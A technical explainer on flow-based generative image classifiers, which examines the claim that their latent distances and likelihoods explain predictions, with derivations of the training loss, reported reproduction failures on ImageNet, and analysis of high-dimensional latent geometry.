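# Built-in explanations from generative classifiers: what latent structure and learned likelihoods can explain about predictions

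## What a generative classifier is and what it is said to explain

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs, such as photographs, into a fixed set of classes, such as "cat" and "dog". Most image classifiers are discriminative, which means they learn only the probability of each class given the image. A generative classifier instead learns how probable an image would be if it came from each class, and it predicts the class that makes the image most probable.

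Modelling whole images is harder than telling classes apart, but one proposed reason to do it is to explain predictions. In *Generative Classifiers as a Basis for Trustworthy Image Classification*, Mackowiak, Köthe and colleagues (2020) argued that such a model already contains explanations of its own predictions, so it doesn't need a separate explanation method. Judging that argument requires knowing roughly what the model computes to make a prediction.

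### Elephants, dogs and Bayes' rule

Lecture notes for Stanford's machine learning course CS229 use elephants and dogs to introduce the distinction between discriminative and generative algorithms. Given measurements of many labelled animals, a discriminative algorithm searches for a line that separates the elephants from the dogs, and it classifies a new animal by which side of the line it falls on. A generative algorithm builds one model of what elephants look like and another of what dogs look like, then compares the new animal with both. A goldfish would still fall on one side of the line, but it could match both generative models very poorly.

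Bayes' rule turns the two matches into a prediction. Write x for the input and y for the class:

p(y|x) = p(x|y) p(y) / p(x)

The likelihood p(x|y) is the probability (or probability density) of the input given the class. The prior p(y) is how common the class is, regardless of the input, and the posterior p(y|x) is the probability of the class given the input. The denominator p(x) is the overall likelihood of the input, the sum of p(x|y) p(y) over all classes. Suppose an animal's measurements have a likelihood of 0.02 under the dog model and 0.0001 under the elephant model. If dogs and elephants are equally common, the posterior for "dog" is 0.995. If 99 of every 100 animals are elephants and the other is a dog, it drops to 0.67.

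The Stanford notes add that someone who only wants the prediction can skip the denominator, p(x), because it is the same for every class. This matters for explanation because p(x) measures how ordinary the input is. The goldfish would have a very low p(x), but that does not affect the choice between "elephant" and "dog".

*Generative or Discriminative?* (2025), which tests both approaches on text, traces the comparison between them back to work by Efron in 1975. In *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, Ng and Jordan (2001) compared logistic regression, which is discriminative, with naive Bayes, a generative method that assumes the features of an input are independent of each other once the class is known. Logistic regression had the lower error with unlimited training data, but naive Bayes could approach its own, higher limit with much less data. The independence assumption is a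 poor one for images, where neighbouring pixels are clearly related, so Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2019), in *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?*, replaced naive Bayes with deep generative networks that do not need it.

Interest has since revived. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) argues that a discriminative network can do well in training by relying on a few spurious features, while a generative one can't rely on those alone because it has to model the entire input. If that is right, a generative classifier should also contain more information to use in an explanation. This doesn't guarantee a better explanation, because the model also covers parts of the image that are irrelevant to the class, such as the wallpaper behind a cat.

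### Latent codes and normalizing flows

Mackowiak and colleagues built their classifier from a normalizing flow, which is an invertible neural network. The network f takes an image x and returns a list of numbers z = f(x), the image's latent code. Running the network backwards recovers the image from the code, so the code must have as many numbers as the image, which is 150,528 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. The latent space is the space of all possible codes.

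"Latent" normally describes something hidden that has to be inferred. Papamakarios, Nalisnick and colleagues (2019), in *Normalizing Flows for Probabilistic Modeling and Inference*, prefer to avoid the word for flows because the input completely determines its code, though it is still commonly used. An attraction of flows is that they give both the code and the likelihood exactly. Variational autoencoders, another family of generative models with latent codes, have to approximate the distribution of codes that could lie behind an input, as *From Classical Probabilistic Latent Variable Models to Modern Generative AI* (2025) explains.

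How does an invertible map produce a likelihood? The designer picks a simple distribution for the codes, usually a Gaussian (the bell curve, in many dimensions), and training adjusts f until the codes of real images roughly follow it. The density of an image is then the density of its code, corrected for how much f stretches or squeezes the space around that image. This is the change-of-variables formula:

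p(x) = p_Z(f(x)) · |det J(x)|

Here p_Z is the chosen distribution of codes, and the second factor is the correction. For example, suppose each input is a single number, f halves it, and the codes follow a standard Gaussian, whose peak density is about 0.40. The inputs are then spread over twice the length of the codes, so their peak density must be half as high, 0.20, to keep the total probability at one. The factor of one half is the derivative of f. With many numbers, the derivative becomes the Jacobian J, the table of all partial derivatives, and the absolute value of its determinant gives the change in volume. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) describes the Jacobian as a "local linear lens" because even a complicated map looks linear close to any one point.

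A practical flow chains many simple invertible steps. Papamakarios and colleagues use this chain to explain the name "normalizing flow". Samples "flow" through the steps, and going from data to codes, the steps "normalize" the data into the chosen distribution, often a normal one. The volume factors of the steps multiply, so the likelihood stays computable however long the chain is.

Up to this point the classes have played no part. Mackowiak and colleagues bring them in by giving each class its own Gaussian in latent space, centred on a class mean μ_y and with unit variance in every direction. The likelihood of an image under a class becomes, in logarithms,

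log p(x|y) = −½ ‖f(x) − μ_y‖² + log |det J(x)| + constant

The first term is half the squared distance between the image's code and the class mean, with a minus sign. The Jacobian term is the same for every class, so it cancels when Bayes' rule compares the classes:

p(y|x) = p(y) exp(−½ ‖f(x) − μ_y‖²) / Σ_k p(k) exp(−½ ‖f(x) − μ_k‖²)

If the classes are equally common, the model predicts the class whose mean is nearest to the code. All the difficulty is in f, because the last step only compares distances. Ardizzone, Rother and colleagues (2020) developed this type of classifier and the loss that trains it in *Training Normalizing Flows with the Information Bottleneck for Competitive Generative Classification*. They point out that the last step is a naive Bayes classifier. Its independence assumption fails badly for pixels, but their training enforces it for the latent coordinates.

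The flow-based method in *Flowing Backwards* (2025) classifies differently, by feeding the class to the network as a vector. It starts with an equal blend of all the class vectors, computes the image's likelihood under that blend, and predicts the class whose share, if increased, would raise the likelihood fastest. The prediction still comes from a learned density, but the method doesn't measure distances to class means. An explanation based on those distances is therefore specific to one design and may not apply to other generative classifiers.

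### How people explain ordinary networks

ResNet, a common image network, has about 50 million learned parameters and performs about ten billion arithmetic operations to classify one image, as *Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018) reports. Nobody can read through all of that, so researchers have developed tools that extract something shorter. Most of these tools are post-hoc, which *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models* (2026) describes as using external tools to reconstruct readable states from completed runs of a model that does not expose those states itself.

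A post-hoc attribution method takes a trained model and one of its predictions and scores how much each part of the input mattered to the output. LIME, a well-known example, alters the input in many small ways, records how the output changes, and fits a linear model to the results. The linear model's weights are the scores.

A saliency map displays scores of this kind as an image, with the influential regions bright. One way to make a map is to cover one patch of the image at a time and see how the output changes. Computing the gradient of the output with respect to every pixel is faster, but Gilpin and colleagues caution that gradients can miss important information flowing through a network. This weakness has led to a family of alternative methods.

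A counterfactual is a changed version of an input that the model would assign to another class, such as the same face without the smile for a network that detects smiling. It describes the model, not causes in the world. Producing realistic counterfactuals for a discriminative classifier can require training another model. For example, *LeapFactual* (2025) trains a separate flow-based network that receives the classifier's predicted labels.

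### The claim

Mackowiak and colleagues object to post-hoc methods because different methods can give different explanations of the same prediction, and nothing guarantees that any of these explanations is faithful, meaning that it correctly reports what the network did. They propose reading explanations off a generative classifier instead, "using only the structure of latent space and the learned likelihoods". They demonstrated this on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, whereas earlier generative classifiers had mostly been used on small and simple images. Their examples include plots of where an image falls among the class means, a measure of similarity between classes, and heatmaps that divide the class probability among regions of the image.

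In their 2021 paper at the computer vision conference CVPR, Mackowiak and colleagues grant that other algorithms can produce similar results for discriminative networks. The claimed advantage of generative classifiers is only that the explanations are already there when training ends. Researchers still make this claim for newer models. *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier* (2025), for example, cites the 2021 paper and extends the claim to visual autoregressive models, which generate an image scale by scale.

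Mackowiak and colleagues place their approach in a taxonomy from Gilpin and colleagues, which has three categories. Some methods, such as saliency maps and LIME, explain a network's processing, or why a particular input led to a particular output. Others explain its representations, or what information its layers and units hold. The third category is "explanation-producing" systems, whose designers chose an architecture that makes the system's behaviour easier to interpret. Post-hoc tools mostly fall into the first two categories. Mackowiak and colleagues suggest that "it could be argued" that generative classifiers are explanation-producing, which they take to mean that the models are intrinsically explainable and need no additional algorithms.

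This reading is somewhat generous. Gilpin and colleagues allow an explanation-producing system to have additional parts. Their examples include networks that learn from human-written explanations to generate a "because" sentence, and they observe that one such system composes its explanation after making the decision. Belonging to the category is therefore little evidence that a system's explanations are faithful. Their examples also include networks with disentangled representations, in which each dimension represents one meaningful factor, but a flow trained on likelihoods is not trained to separate factors in this way.

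It is more useful to sort models by when people can read them. *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models* separates models that are readable before they run, such as decision trees, from models that need reconstruction afterwards, and adds a less studied group in which readable states appear during the run. A flow with Gaussian classes has parts that fit each group. Anyone can list the distances between class means before the model processes an image, and the latent code appears while the model runs, but the network that computes the code is as hard to read as any other deep network.

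### Fitting both classes or neither

The most persuasive argument for the claim concerns uncertainty. Posteriors must sum to one over the classes, but likelihoods need not. Mackowiak and colleagues illustrate the difference with two classifiers for cats and dogs. For a normal input, the discriminative classifier outputs 0.55 for "cat" and 0.45 for "dog", and the generative one gives likelihoods of 6.3 and 6.1, which can exceed one because they are densities. For an unrelated input, the discriminative outputs are still close to even, at 0.42 and 0.58, but the likelihoods fall to 0.014 and 0.017.

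A small calculation with a two-dimensional latent space shows why this happens. The space has two equally common classes, with means at (−1, 0) and (1, 0) and unit variance. One code is at (0.1, 0), almost midway between the means, and another is at (0.1, 6), far above both.

| Code | Log density, class 1 | Log density, class 2 | Posterior of class 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0) | −2.44 | −2.24 | 0.55 |
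| (0.1, 6) | −20.44 | −20.24 | 0.55 |

The squared distances from (0.1, 0) to the two means are 1.21 and 0.81. Half the difference, 0.2, is the gap in log density, which gives a posterior of 1/(1 + e^(−0.2)), or 0.55. Moving the code up by 6 to (0.1, 6) adds 36 to both squared distances, so the gap and the posterior stay the same. But each log density falls by 18, which lowers the density under either class by a factor of about 66 million. Only about one sample in a hundred million from class 2 would land that far from its mean. The posterior alone therefore cannot distinguish the first code, which fits both classes tolerably well, from the second, which fits neither.

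Even a code that is classified with high confidence can have a low density. A code at (3, 6) gets a posterior of 0.998 for class 2, although its density is even lower than that of the code at (0.1, 6).

In this example the posterior is 1/(1 + e^(−2z₁)), which depends only on the horizontal coordinate z₁ and has the form of a logistic regression. The Stanford notes show that Gaussian classes with a shared covariance always produce a posterior of this form, but that other distributions, such as the Poisson, produce one too. Someone who has only the posterior therefore cannot determine the likelihoods.

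A discriminative network also computes raw scores, called logits, which do not have to sum to one, and then converts them into probabilities. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so training on the probabilities does not determine the logits' overall level. Li and colleagues stress that the logit in a generative classifier does have a definite meaning, because it is log p(x, y), the log probability of the input and the class together. They consider an image of a cat that an attacker has altered so that the classifier labels it "dog". Either the image really is ambiguous, or its logit for "dog" will be unusually low under a perfect generative model, in which case the system can reject the image.

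The word "perfect" matters there, because trained models sometimes give high likelihoods to inputs quite unlike their training data. The toy example's difference of 18 also may not carry over to real images, because it compares only densities in latent space. The likelihood of a real image also includes the Jacobian term, which varies from image to image and could widen the gap or close it.

### Three questions for any explanation

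Gilpin and colleagues judge explanations by completeness (how accurately they describe the system's operation) and interpretability (how well a person can understand them). It is hard to achieve both. For example, a printout of every parameter and operation in a network would be perfectly complete, but nobody could use it. These two standards, together with the promise that nothing has to be added after training, suggest three questions to ask about each kind of explanation.

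One test of an explanation is whether it uses the same computation as the decision. Distances to the class means pass this test because the posterior is a function of those distances and the priors. The overall likelihood p(x) may be very useful for recognizing an input that fits neither class, but it fails the test. The model would have predicted the same class without computing p(x), so p(x) cannot be the reason for the prediction.

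*Does it need choices or machinery added after training?* A second network that produces counterfactuals is added machinery. A smaller addition, which is easier to overlook, is the choice of which two directions to show when drawing a space with 150,528 dimensions. A different choice could give a different impression of the same decision.

A generative classifier's explanation may not mean anything to a person. "The code lies nearest to the mean for 'dog'" is clear, but it doesn't explain what in the photograph put the code there. A discriminative network also ends in simple arithmetic on numbers that nobody can name. Rotating the entire latent space, class means included, leaves every likelihood unchanged, so the likelihood gives no reason for any single axis to match a feature such as fur or ears. Asking people whether they find an explanation convincing does not settle the matter, because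 people tend to favour simple descriptions. Gilpin and colleagues repeat a warning that researchers who rely on such ratings may build persuasive systems rather than transparent ones.

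## How the latent space is trained and what it costs in accuracy

The distances and densities in a flow classifier can explain only what the model learned in training. The simplest way to train one is maximum likelihood, which adjusts the network and the class means to make the training images as probable as possible under their own labels. This gives reasonable densities but surprisingly poor classifiers.

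### Why maximum likelihood neglects the label

Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*, explained the problem by splitting the loss for a labelled image into two parts:

−log p(x, y) = −log p(x) − log p(y|x)

The term −log p(x) measures how well the model describes the image, and −log p(y|x) measures how well it predicts the label. If the model ignores the label and gives all C classes the same probability, the second term is only log C.

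With logarithms to base 2, the loss is the number of bits needed to store the image and its label when the model is used to compress them. CIFAR-10 contains small photographs in ten classes, so each label carries at most 3.3 bits of information. The plain flow that Fetaya and colleagues trained needed 3.47 bits for each of the 3,072 colour values in an image, or about 10,700 bits in total. The label therefore accounts for at most 0.03% of the loss. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes but far larger images, the share is below 0.003%.

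A perfect model would still learn the label to save the last few bits, but real networks have limited capacity, and a slightly better description of grass or sky can save more bits than the label does. Ignoring the label is also safer, because it adds at most 3.3 bits to the loss, while the penalty for a confident mistake has no upper limit.

The plain model of Fetaya and colleagues classified only 56.8% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Giving the label more weight in the loss raised this to 83.2%, but it also raised the storage needed for an image from 3.47 to 3.54 bits per value. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the plain model reached 96.9%. The label "3" determines most of the pixels in a digit image, whereas a photograph labelled "cat" can vary widely in pose, position and background.

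A further experiment tested this explanation on MNIST digits pasted onto CIFAR-10 backgrounds. A model with extra weight on the label still classified 98% of the digits correctly. But like the CIFAR-10 model, it failed to assign low likelihoods to blends of two images from different classes. On plain MNIST, such blends had received low likelihoods. So a model can classify well and still have poor densities if the images vary a lot in ways unrelated to the class.

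Ardizzone and colleagues' own flow did even worse. Trained by maximum likelihood, it reached 38% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 2% on CIFAR-100, where random guessing would give 1%.

### Deriving the information-bottleneck loss

Their remedy starts from the information bottleneck, a principle from information theory. It holds that a good representation Z should keep what is informative about the label Y and forget the rest of the input X. In symbols, training should minimize

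I(X, Z) − β I(Y, Z)

where I is mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity reveals about another. A flow forgets nothing, because it is invertible, and this makes I(X, Z) infinite. Ardizzone and colleagues get round this by adding a little noise to every pixel, about a quarter of the step between neighbouring brightness levels. The code then reveals the original image only up to the noise.

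The mutual information between the image and the code is the uncertainty about the code minus the uncertainty that remains once the image is known. The first is the average of −log p_Z(f(x)). Once the image is known, only the noise is uncertain, and the network stretches the noise by its Jacobian, so the remaining uncertainty is the average of log |det J(x)| plus a constant. Up to that constant, the difference is the average of −log p_Z(f(x)) − log |det J(x)|, which equals the average of −log p(x) by the change-of-variables formula. The term meant to make the network discard information about the image is therefore the ordinary training loss of a normalizing flow.

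The label term is easier to handle. The dataset fixes the uncertainty about the label before the code Z is known, so maximizing I(Y, Z) amounts to maximizing the average of log p(y|x).

To write both terms out, let d_k = ‖f(x) − μ_k‖ be the distance from the code to the mean of class k, and let

S = log Σ_k p(k) exp(−½ d_k²)

Leaving out constants, the two terms and the full loss are

L_X = −log p(x) = −S − log |det J(x)|

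L_Y = −log p(y|x) = ½ d_y² − log p(y) + S

L = L_X + β L_Y = β(½ d_y² − log p(y)) + (β − 1) S − log |det J(x)|

L_X fits the codes to the mixture of Gaussians without regard to the label, and L_Y rewards a high posterior probability for the correct class. In the combined formula, the d_y² term pulls the code towards the mean of its own class. S is large when the code is close to any class mean, so penalizing S pushes the code away from all the class means, including the wrong ones. At β = 1 the penalty on S disappears and the loss is plain maximum likelihood. Nothing then discourages the class Gaussians from overlapping, and Ardizzone and colleagues observe that the class means tend to collapse together.

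### Two complications in the published loss

Ardizzone and colleagues divide L_X by the number of dimensions so that the two terms have similar sizes. On CIFAR-10, a weight of 1 on their scale corresponds to β = 3,072 in the formula above. The "β" that Mackowiak and colleagues report for ImageNet appears to be this rescaled weight, because their test values of L_X match bits per dimension rather than bits per image. If so, even their β = 1 model was trained with the label weighted about 150,000 times as heavily as in maximum likelihood.

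With this rescaling, the IB-INN loss is also nearly the same as the earlier reweighted loss of Fetaya and colleagues, −log p(x|y)/D − log p(y|x), where D is the number of dimensions. Expanding p(x|y) with Bayes' rule turns their loss into the IB-INN loss with a rescaled weight of 1 + 1/D, or 1.0003 on CIFAR-10. The information bottleneck therefore provides a justification for the loss more than a new loss. Ardizzone and colleagues reached 89.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a weight of 1, compared with 83.2% for the earlier model, so the improvement must come mostly from the architecture and the training procedure.

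Anyone implementing the method should also know that the formulas printed in the preprint by Mackowiak and colleagues do not match these definitions. In place of −S, their L_X has

½ log Σ_k exp(d_k² − 2 log p(k))

The printed expression has the wrong sign on the distances, so the farthest class mean dominates the sum instead of the nearest. If two equally common classes have means 6 units apart, the correct expression gives 0.7 for a code on one of the means and 4.5 for a code halfway between them. The printed expression gives 18.7 and 5.5, so minimizing it would favour the halfway point.

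Their printed L_Y has the same sign error inside a softmax and lacks the minus sign in front. The two errors partly cancel, so minimizing L_Y still moves a code towards its own class mean. But it would barely correct badly misclassified images, and it would keep increasing the separation of correctly classified images without limit.

These look like printing errors rather than the loss that Mackowiak and colleagues used. The printed L_Y is the logarithm of a probability, so it cannot be positive, but the reported test values are all around 8. The practical formula for L_X in the appendix of Ardizzone and colleagues has a similar sign error, although their main derivation is correct.

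### An invertible version of ResNet-50

Mackowiak and colleagues modelled their ImageNet network on ResNet-50, replacing each of its blocks with an invertible one called an affine coupling block. The block splits its input into halves u₁ and u₂, leaves u₁ alone, and uses it to rescale and shift the other half:

v₁ = u₁,  v₂ = s(u₁) · u₂ + t(u₁)

The block is easy to invert. Since v₁ equals u₁, s and t can be recomputed from v₁, which gives u₂ = (v₂ − t(v₁)) / s(v₁). Small convolutional networks compute s and t, and these networks never have to be inverted. The log determinant of the Jacobian is also easy to compute, because it is the sum of the logarithms of the scale factors. A fixed random rotation then mixes the channels so that the next block changes a different half.

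An ordinary ResNet discards information through its layers and finally averages each feature map down to a single number. The invertible network can't discard information, so it converts each of its 3,072 final maps of 7 by 7 values into an average and 48 numbers that describe the remaining spatial variation. Together these are the 150,528 coordinates of the latent code.

A freely learned mean for each of 1,000 classes would take about 150 million parameters, more than the rest of the network. Mackowiak and colleagues therefore learn only the 3,072 averages freely and build the other coordinates of every class mean from 128 shared vectors. The averages contribute by far the most to classification, though removing the class differences from the other coordinates lowers accuracy by several percentage points. Comparing classes by distance in the full latent space therefore depends mostly on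 about 2% of the coordinates.

The distances also depend on label smoothing, which sets the training target for the correct class slightly below 100%. Without it, the loss would keep pushing the class means apart indefinitely. The absolute distance between two classes therefore depends partly on this setting, as well as on how different the classes look.

Invertibility roughly doubles the computation, from 4.07 to 9.08 billion operations per image. The network has 55.4 million parameters, compared with 23.5 million for ResNet-50. With the output layer and the class means included, the totals are 77.5 million and 25.6 million.

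### More accuracy, worse densities

Mackowiak and colleagues (2021) reported that ImageNet accuracy rose from 67.3% at β = 1 to 76.3% at β = ∞, where training uses only L_Y. ResNet-50 reached 77.4%. All three accuracies come from averaging predictions over ten crops of each image. Over the same range of β, the densities worsened from 4.34 to 47.0 bits per dimension, compared with 2.59 for a flow trained only on L_X.

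A model that assigns equal probability to every possible brightness would score 8 bits per colour value, the same as an uncompressed image. The IB-INN is already worse at β = 4, with 8.72 bits, and from there upward it gives real photographs a lower likelihood than the equal-probability model does.

This happens even as classification improves because, as in the earlier two-dimensional example, a code can drift far from every class mean without changing the posterior. L_Y does not penalize this drift, and it does not include the Jacobian. Only L_X keeps the codes distributed according to the Gaussians, and a high β reduces its relative weight.

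The most accurate models therefore have the least credible densities. Explanations based on distances to the class means remain faithful at every β, but distinguishing an input that fits both classes from one that fits neither depends on the densities, so the most accurate models do this least reliably. Calibration also tends to worsen as β rises.

A low β also has a drawback, which is that the network's features respond mainly to nearby pixels. Mackowiak and colleagues measured how strongly the features just before the final pooling step respond to pixels at different distances. For β up to 4, the response was concentrated in a region only about 64 pixels wide, the width that repeated downsampling would produce without any spatial convolutions. At higher β, it looked more like an ordinary ResNet's. They suggest that local detail may matter more for the likelihood than long-range structure.

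### Attempts to reproduce the ImageNet results

In *This Probably Looks Exactly Like That* (2024), Carmichael, Redgrave and colleagues introduced ProtoFlow, a flow classifier that represents each class by several Gaussians instead of one. They considered building it on the IB-INN but could not reproduce that model's published ImageNet accuracy.

| β | Bits per dimension | Reported accuracy | Accuracy found by Carmichael and colleagues |
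|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.34 | 67.3% | 25.3% |
| 2 | 6.14 | 71.7% | 0.6% |
| 4 | 8.72 | 73.7% | 0.2% |
| 8 | 12.35 | 74.6% | 0.1% |
| 16 | 17.43 | 75.5% | 0.8% |
| 32 | 22.68 | 76.2% | 36.8% |
| ∞ | 47.01 | 76.3% | 74.4% |

They trained the β = 8 model for ten more epochs with the original script, following a suggestion in a public bug report open since 2021, but its accuracy stayed below 1%. They did not retrain the other models because of the resources required. They add that Peters also failed to reach the reported accuracy with the IB-INN in a 2022 master's thesis.

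Several models in the table barely beat random guessing, which would be right 0.1% of the time among 1,000 classes, while those at both ends of the range partly or fully work. A method that was simply less accurate than advertised should not produce this pattern. Damaged weights or a mismatch between the weights and the code seem more likely, though nobody has confirmed either.

*Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier* (ICLR 2026) later reported an accuracy of 51.1% for the β = 1 model on ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes and 50 test images per class. This can't be compared directly with 67.3% or 25.3%, which are for all 1,000 classes. The reported 9.2 billion operations per image also suggest one pass through the network, whereas ten crops would need ten passes.

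But having fewer classes should make the test much easier. ResNet-50 scores 91.9% on ImageNet-100, well above its 77.4% on the full set. Using one crop instead of ten normally lowers accuracy by a few points at most, so a model with 67.3% on the full set should score far above 51.1% on ImageNet-100. A model with 25.3% on the full set could plausibly score 51.1% on the subset, so the two checks seem consistent with each other but not with the original claim of 67.3%.

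Both checks appear to rely on the published weights, so they cannot rule out that the original training run reached 67.3%. The β = 1 model available to other researchers falls well short of that figure. Only β = ∞ comes close to the reported accuracy, and at that setting the network is in effect a discriminative classifier with an invertible architecture. The evidence that a flow can combine useful densities with competitive accuracy on ImageNet is therefore rather weak.

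The evidence is better on smaller images. Carmichael and colleagues report that ProtoFlow reaches 91.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 3.95 bits per dimension. The IB-INN with a rescaled weight of 1 is worse on both measures, at 89.7% and 5.25 bits, so a better flow can improve both accuracy and density estimation. However, ProtoFlow had the advantage of a backbone already trained to model ImageNet images, and it only handles images up to 64 by 64 pixels. On CUB-200, a harder dataset of 200 bird species, it reached 50.6%, compared with 76.4% for a discriminative prototype network that used larger images.

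### How accurate generative classifiers are now

Flows are no longer the most accurate generative classifiers. Zimmermann (2021), in *Score-Based Generative Classifiers*, already found that score-based models, which are closely related to diffusion models, were closing the accuracy gap to discriminative networks. The ICLR 2026 results on ImageNet-100 show how far newer models have come and how much computation they use:

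| Classifier | Accuracy | Billion operations per image |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 (discriminative) | 94.2% | 16.9 |
| ResNet-50 (discriminative) | 91.9% | 4.1 |
| Diffusion classifier | 90.3% | 415,056 |
| A-VARC+ (autoregressive) | 89.3% | 4,649 |
| Unmodified autoregressive classifier | 83.3% | 14,105 |
| IB-INN, β = 1 | 51.1% | 9.2 |

The best generative classifier is now less than two points behind ResNet-50, but it needs about 100,000 times as much computation. A flow with Gaussian classes uses the class only at the last step, so the network runs once, and comparing the code with all the class means adds little computation. An autoregressive or diffusion model takes the class as an input, so it has to run again for every candidate class, and a diffusion model needs many runs per class to estimate each likelihood.

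*Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier* introduces A-VARC+ to reduce the computation needed to classify an image. The underlying model represents an image as 680 discrete tokens, arranged in grids from coarse to fine. A-VARC+ first compares all the classes using only the coarser grids and keeps the best ten. It then computes the full likelihood for those ten and examines the best three more carefully.

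Two further changes improve its accuracy. The likelihoods were unstable, because adding noise too small to see could change 69% of the tokens. Combining the likelihoods of several slightly noisy versions of the image raised accuracy from 83.3% to 88.3%. Fine-tuning the model to raise the likelihood under the correct label and lower it under a wrong one gave 88.7% by itself. The formula for this fine-tuning differs from the IB-INN loss, but it also penalizes fitting the wrong class, which the original training did not do.

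Better image generation does not guarantee better classification. Before fine-tuning, the smallest of four autoregressive models classified 83.3% of the images correctly and the largest only 65.0%, even though the largest generated the most realistic images. Fine-tuning raised these accuracies to 88.7% and 71.6%, which narrowed the gap slightly. The larger models could predict the next tokens well from the structure of the image even when given the wrong label, the same problem that Fetaya and colleagues had found in flows.

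## Explaining a decision by positions and distances in latent space

The most direct way to explain a flow classifier's decision is to report which class means are near the image's latent code z and how those classes lie relative to each other. Mackowiak and colleagues argue that the code's position among the surrounding classes fully determines the decision, and that the only difficulty is visualizing that position.

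### Turning two distances into log odds

Take two classes, a and b. Because the Jacobian term cancels, the difference between their log posteriors depends only on the two distances and the priors:

log p(a|x) − log p(b|x) = ½ ‖z − μ_b‖² − ½ ‖z − μ_a‖² + log p(a) − log p(b)

Two new symbols make this simpler. Let Δμ be the distance between the two means, and let t be the position of the code along the line through them, measured from the midpoint and positive on the side of a. As in the earlier two-dimensional example, moving the code at right angles to this line doesn't affect the comparison, so with equal priors only t matters:

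½ (Δμ/2 + t)² − ½ (Δμ/2 − t)² = Δμ · t

The log odds of class a against class b equal the distance between the class means times t, the code's position along the line through the means, measured from their midpoint toward a. If the means are 2 units apart, a code level with the mean of a has t = 1, which gives log odds of 2 and a posterior of 0.88 for a. At t = 3, well past the mean of a, the posterior is 0.998.

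So the model is not most confident at the class mean. When Mackowiak and colleagues altered images to force a wrong label with very high confidence, the latent codes ended up far outside the region that real images occupy.

The model is only sure to choose the class with the nearest mean if the priors are equal. If b is ten times as common as a, the boundary between them moves from the midpoint towards a by log(10)/Δμ, which is 1.15 units when the means are 2 apart. The mean of a is only 1 unit from the midpoint, so the model would label a code exactly at that mean as b. This doesn't matter on ImageNet, where the model treats all classes as equally common, but it would matter for a rare disease.

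### Drawing the decision

Mackowiak and colleagues plot the code of a single image as a black point. The horizontal axis runs through the means of the two most probable classes, so the code's horizontal position is t. The vertical axis shows the code's distance from that line, measured in the five-dimensional space that the means of the top five classes span. A circle around each of the two means covers 90% of that class in both directions.

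They show four examples. In one, the model is confident and the input is normal. The other three predictions are all uncertain, but for different reasons:

- The two classes themselves are ambiguous. Their circles overlap heavily, so many ordinary members of either class would get a split decision.
- The image has several plausible interpretations. The two circles are mostly separate, so uncertainty between these classes is unusual and comes from this particular image.
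- The input is out-of-distribution, and its code fits neither class well.

The best argument for the plots is probably that they can help a user distinguish these three situations. A posterior of 0.55 could come from any of them, and the user should respond differently to each. For example, better labels might help with ambiguous classes, but it may be wrong to assign any label to an out-of-distribution input.

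They also plotted every boundary at once for a model with ten classes, including goldfish, ambulance and coffee mug. They started from the full model, forced the ten class means into a plane, and fine-tuned the model, which then reached 90% accuracy. The plane splits into Voronoi cells, each containing the points closer to one mean than to any other. Because the means differ only within the plane, the plot leaves out nothing that affects the prediction.

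However, this plot explains the fine-tuned model, not the original, which has 1,000 cells in a space with many more dimensions. In a plane, other classes can surround a class on all sides and limit how far its cell extends. Mackowiak and colleagues note that in high dimensions, essentially every class is at the edge. Its cell then extends to infinity, and confidence grows without limit in at least one direction.

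### Why a flat picture can mislead

If the codes of a class follow a Gaussian with unit variance in all 150,528 dimensions, the squared distance from a code to its class mean averages 150,528. The distance is therefore about 388, with a standard deviation of only about 0.7, so nearly all the codes lie in a thin shell around the mean and practically none are near the mean itself.

The means, by contrast, are very close together. The colour scale that Mackowiak and colleagues give for distances between ImageNet classes runs from 1.5 to 4.0. The classes are therefore more like a thousand shells of radius 388, with centres only a few units apart, than the separate blobs the plots suggest.

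If the means of classes a and b are 2 units apart, a typical code from class a is 387.9794 units from the mean of a and 387.9845 units from the mean of b. The prediction depends on that difference of 0.005, which is reliable because the other 150,527 directions contribute equally to both distances. But it would be strange to describe the code as "close to the mean for a".

The plots avoid this problem by measuring vertical distance in only five dimensions, where a typical code lies about 2 units from the horizontal axis. But this also hides most of what could be unusual about an input. Suppose a code is 400 units from the class mean instead of the typical 388, and the extra distance is all in directions outside the plot. Its log density is then about 4,700 lower than a typical code's. Because it could still appear in the middle of the circle, the plot can't confirm that an input is normal,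 though it can show that one is unusual.

### How far apart two classes are

The distances between class means don't depend on any particular image. Mackowiak and colleagues found that the means of similar classes are closer together than those of dissimilar classes. In their matrix of all 1,000 classes, dog breeds form a visible cluster.

They convert each distance into an expected uncertainty, which is the average probability that the model gives to the losing class when it has to choose between two. For "tabby cat" and "tiger cat" it is 20%. They calculate it with an integral over all possible confidences c from 0.5 to 1, in which each confidence has a weight proportional to

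(c − c²)^(−3/2) exp(−log²(1/c − 1) / (2Δμ²))

There is a shorter route. If the codes follow the model's Gaussians, the average probability of the losing class equals the rate at which the best possible classifier makes mistakes, known as the Bayes error. With equal priors, a code from class a has a position t that follows a Gaussian centred on Δμ/2 with unit variance. The classifier is wrong when t is negative, and by symmetry the same holds for class b. The expected uncertainty is therefore

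Φ(−Δμ/2)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. An uncertainty of 20% requires Δμ/2 = 0.84, so the means for tabby and tiger cats must be about 1.68 units apart.

The integral is correct and gives the same answer, but the published colour scale departs from it at large distances:

| Distance between means | Uncertainty on the published scale | Φ(−Δμ/2) |
|---|---|---|
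| 1.5 | 0.22 | 0.227 |
| 2.0 | 0.16 | 0.159 |
| 2.8 | 0.08 | 0.081 |
| 3.5 | 0.05 | 0.040 |
| 4.0 | 0.04 | 0.023 |

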